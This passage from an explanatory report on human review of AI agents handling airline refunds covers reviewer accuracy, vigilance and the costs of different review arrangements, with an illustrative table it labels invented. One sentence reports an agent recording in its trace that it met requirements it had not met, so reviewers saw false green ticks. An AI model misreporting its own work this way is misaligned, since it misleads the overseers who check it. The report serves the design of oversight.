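The researchers then linked the list to the full trace and compared this new display with the original, using 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. People found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old display.

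One possible reason is that the list showed a green tick whenever the agent had recorded in its trace that it met a requirement, even if it hadn't. This is another reason for the refund desk's review screen to show the booking itself, along with the ledger.

Giving reviewers fewer, riskier cases leaves them more time for each one and makes errors less rare, which should help them detect errors. There is little direct evidence for this. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result only weakly suggests that alertness fades quickly. If it does, planting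 errors and giving immediate feedback could help restore it.

The mammogram and baggage studies give little support for rotating reviewers to another task after a fixed time. Rotation may be more useful for maintaining skills. Staff who regularly handle some requests without the agents stay in practice, and their results show how well people perform unaided.

**Time and authority to refuse.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving a case, and that employers remove targets that reward speed over scrutiny. This advice is sensible but rests more on argument than on experiments. An airline can check whether pressure affects its reviewers by comparing the share of errors they catch on busy and quiet days. It should use this data carefully, because monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance.

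*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. The airline should therefore test a remedy on its own staff, by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

### Errors left after the whole pipeline

Even a good reviewer can make a pipeline worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that found people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The airline therefore has to compare the whole pipeline against people alone and AI alone on the same cases.

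Suppose it replays 10,000 requests that include 100 known wrong payments, with these invented results:

| Arrangement | Wrong payments sent | Correct payments stopped | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 30 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Automated checks alone | 10 | 300 | 0 |
| Checks, then people review every case | 11 | 222 | 10,000 |
| Checks, then people review only the stopped cases | 15 | 30 | 390 |

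When people review every case, they catch 4 of the 10 wrong payments that the checks missed, leaving 6. But they also release 5 of the 90 that the checks had stopped, so 11 wrong payments go out, one more than with the checks alone. The separate detection rates, 70% for the reviewers and 90% for the checks, don't show this.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar problem in the US food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected every real error that the AI system flagged, the combination of AI and ordinary review brought 27 jurisdictions to their target. When they corrected only 60%, the number fell to 24, because flagged cases got no second review. With AI-only review, the numbers were 21 and 17.

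The main result is the number of errors left, but the airline also has to count the correct payments it stops. At the earlier costs of €500 for a wrong payment, €260 for refusing a valid claim and €6 for a review, reviewing only the stopped cases costs about €17,600 in total. The checks alone cost €83,000, mostly because of the 300 passengers who don't get their money. Reviewing every case after the checks costs about €123,000.

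The airline could also require a second person to agree before anyone releases a stopped payment. Reviewers release 275 payments in this example, so the extra reviews would cost €1,650. They would pay for themselves only if the second person caught at least four of the five wrong payments, all of which the first reviewer had missed.
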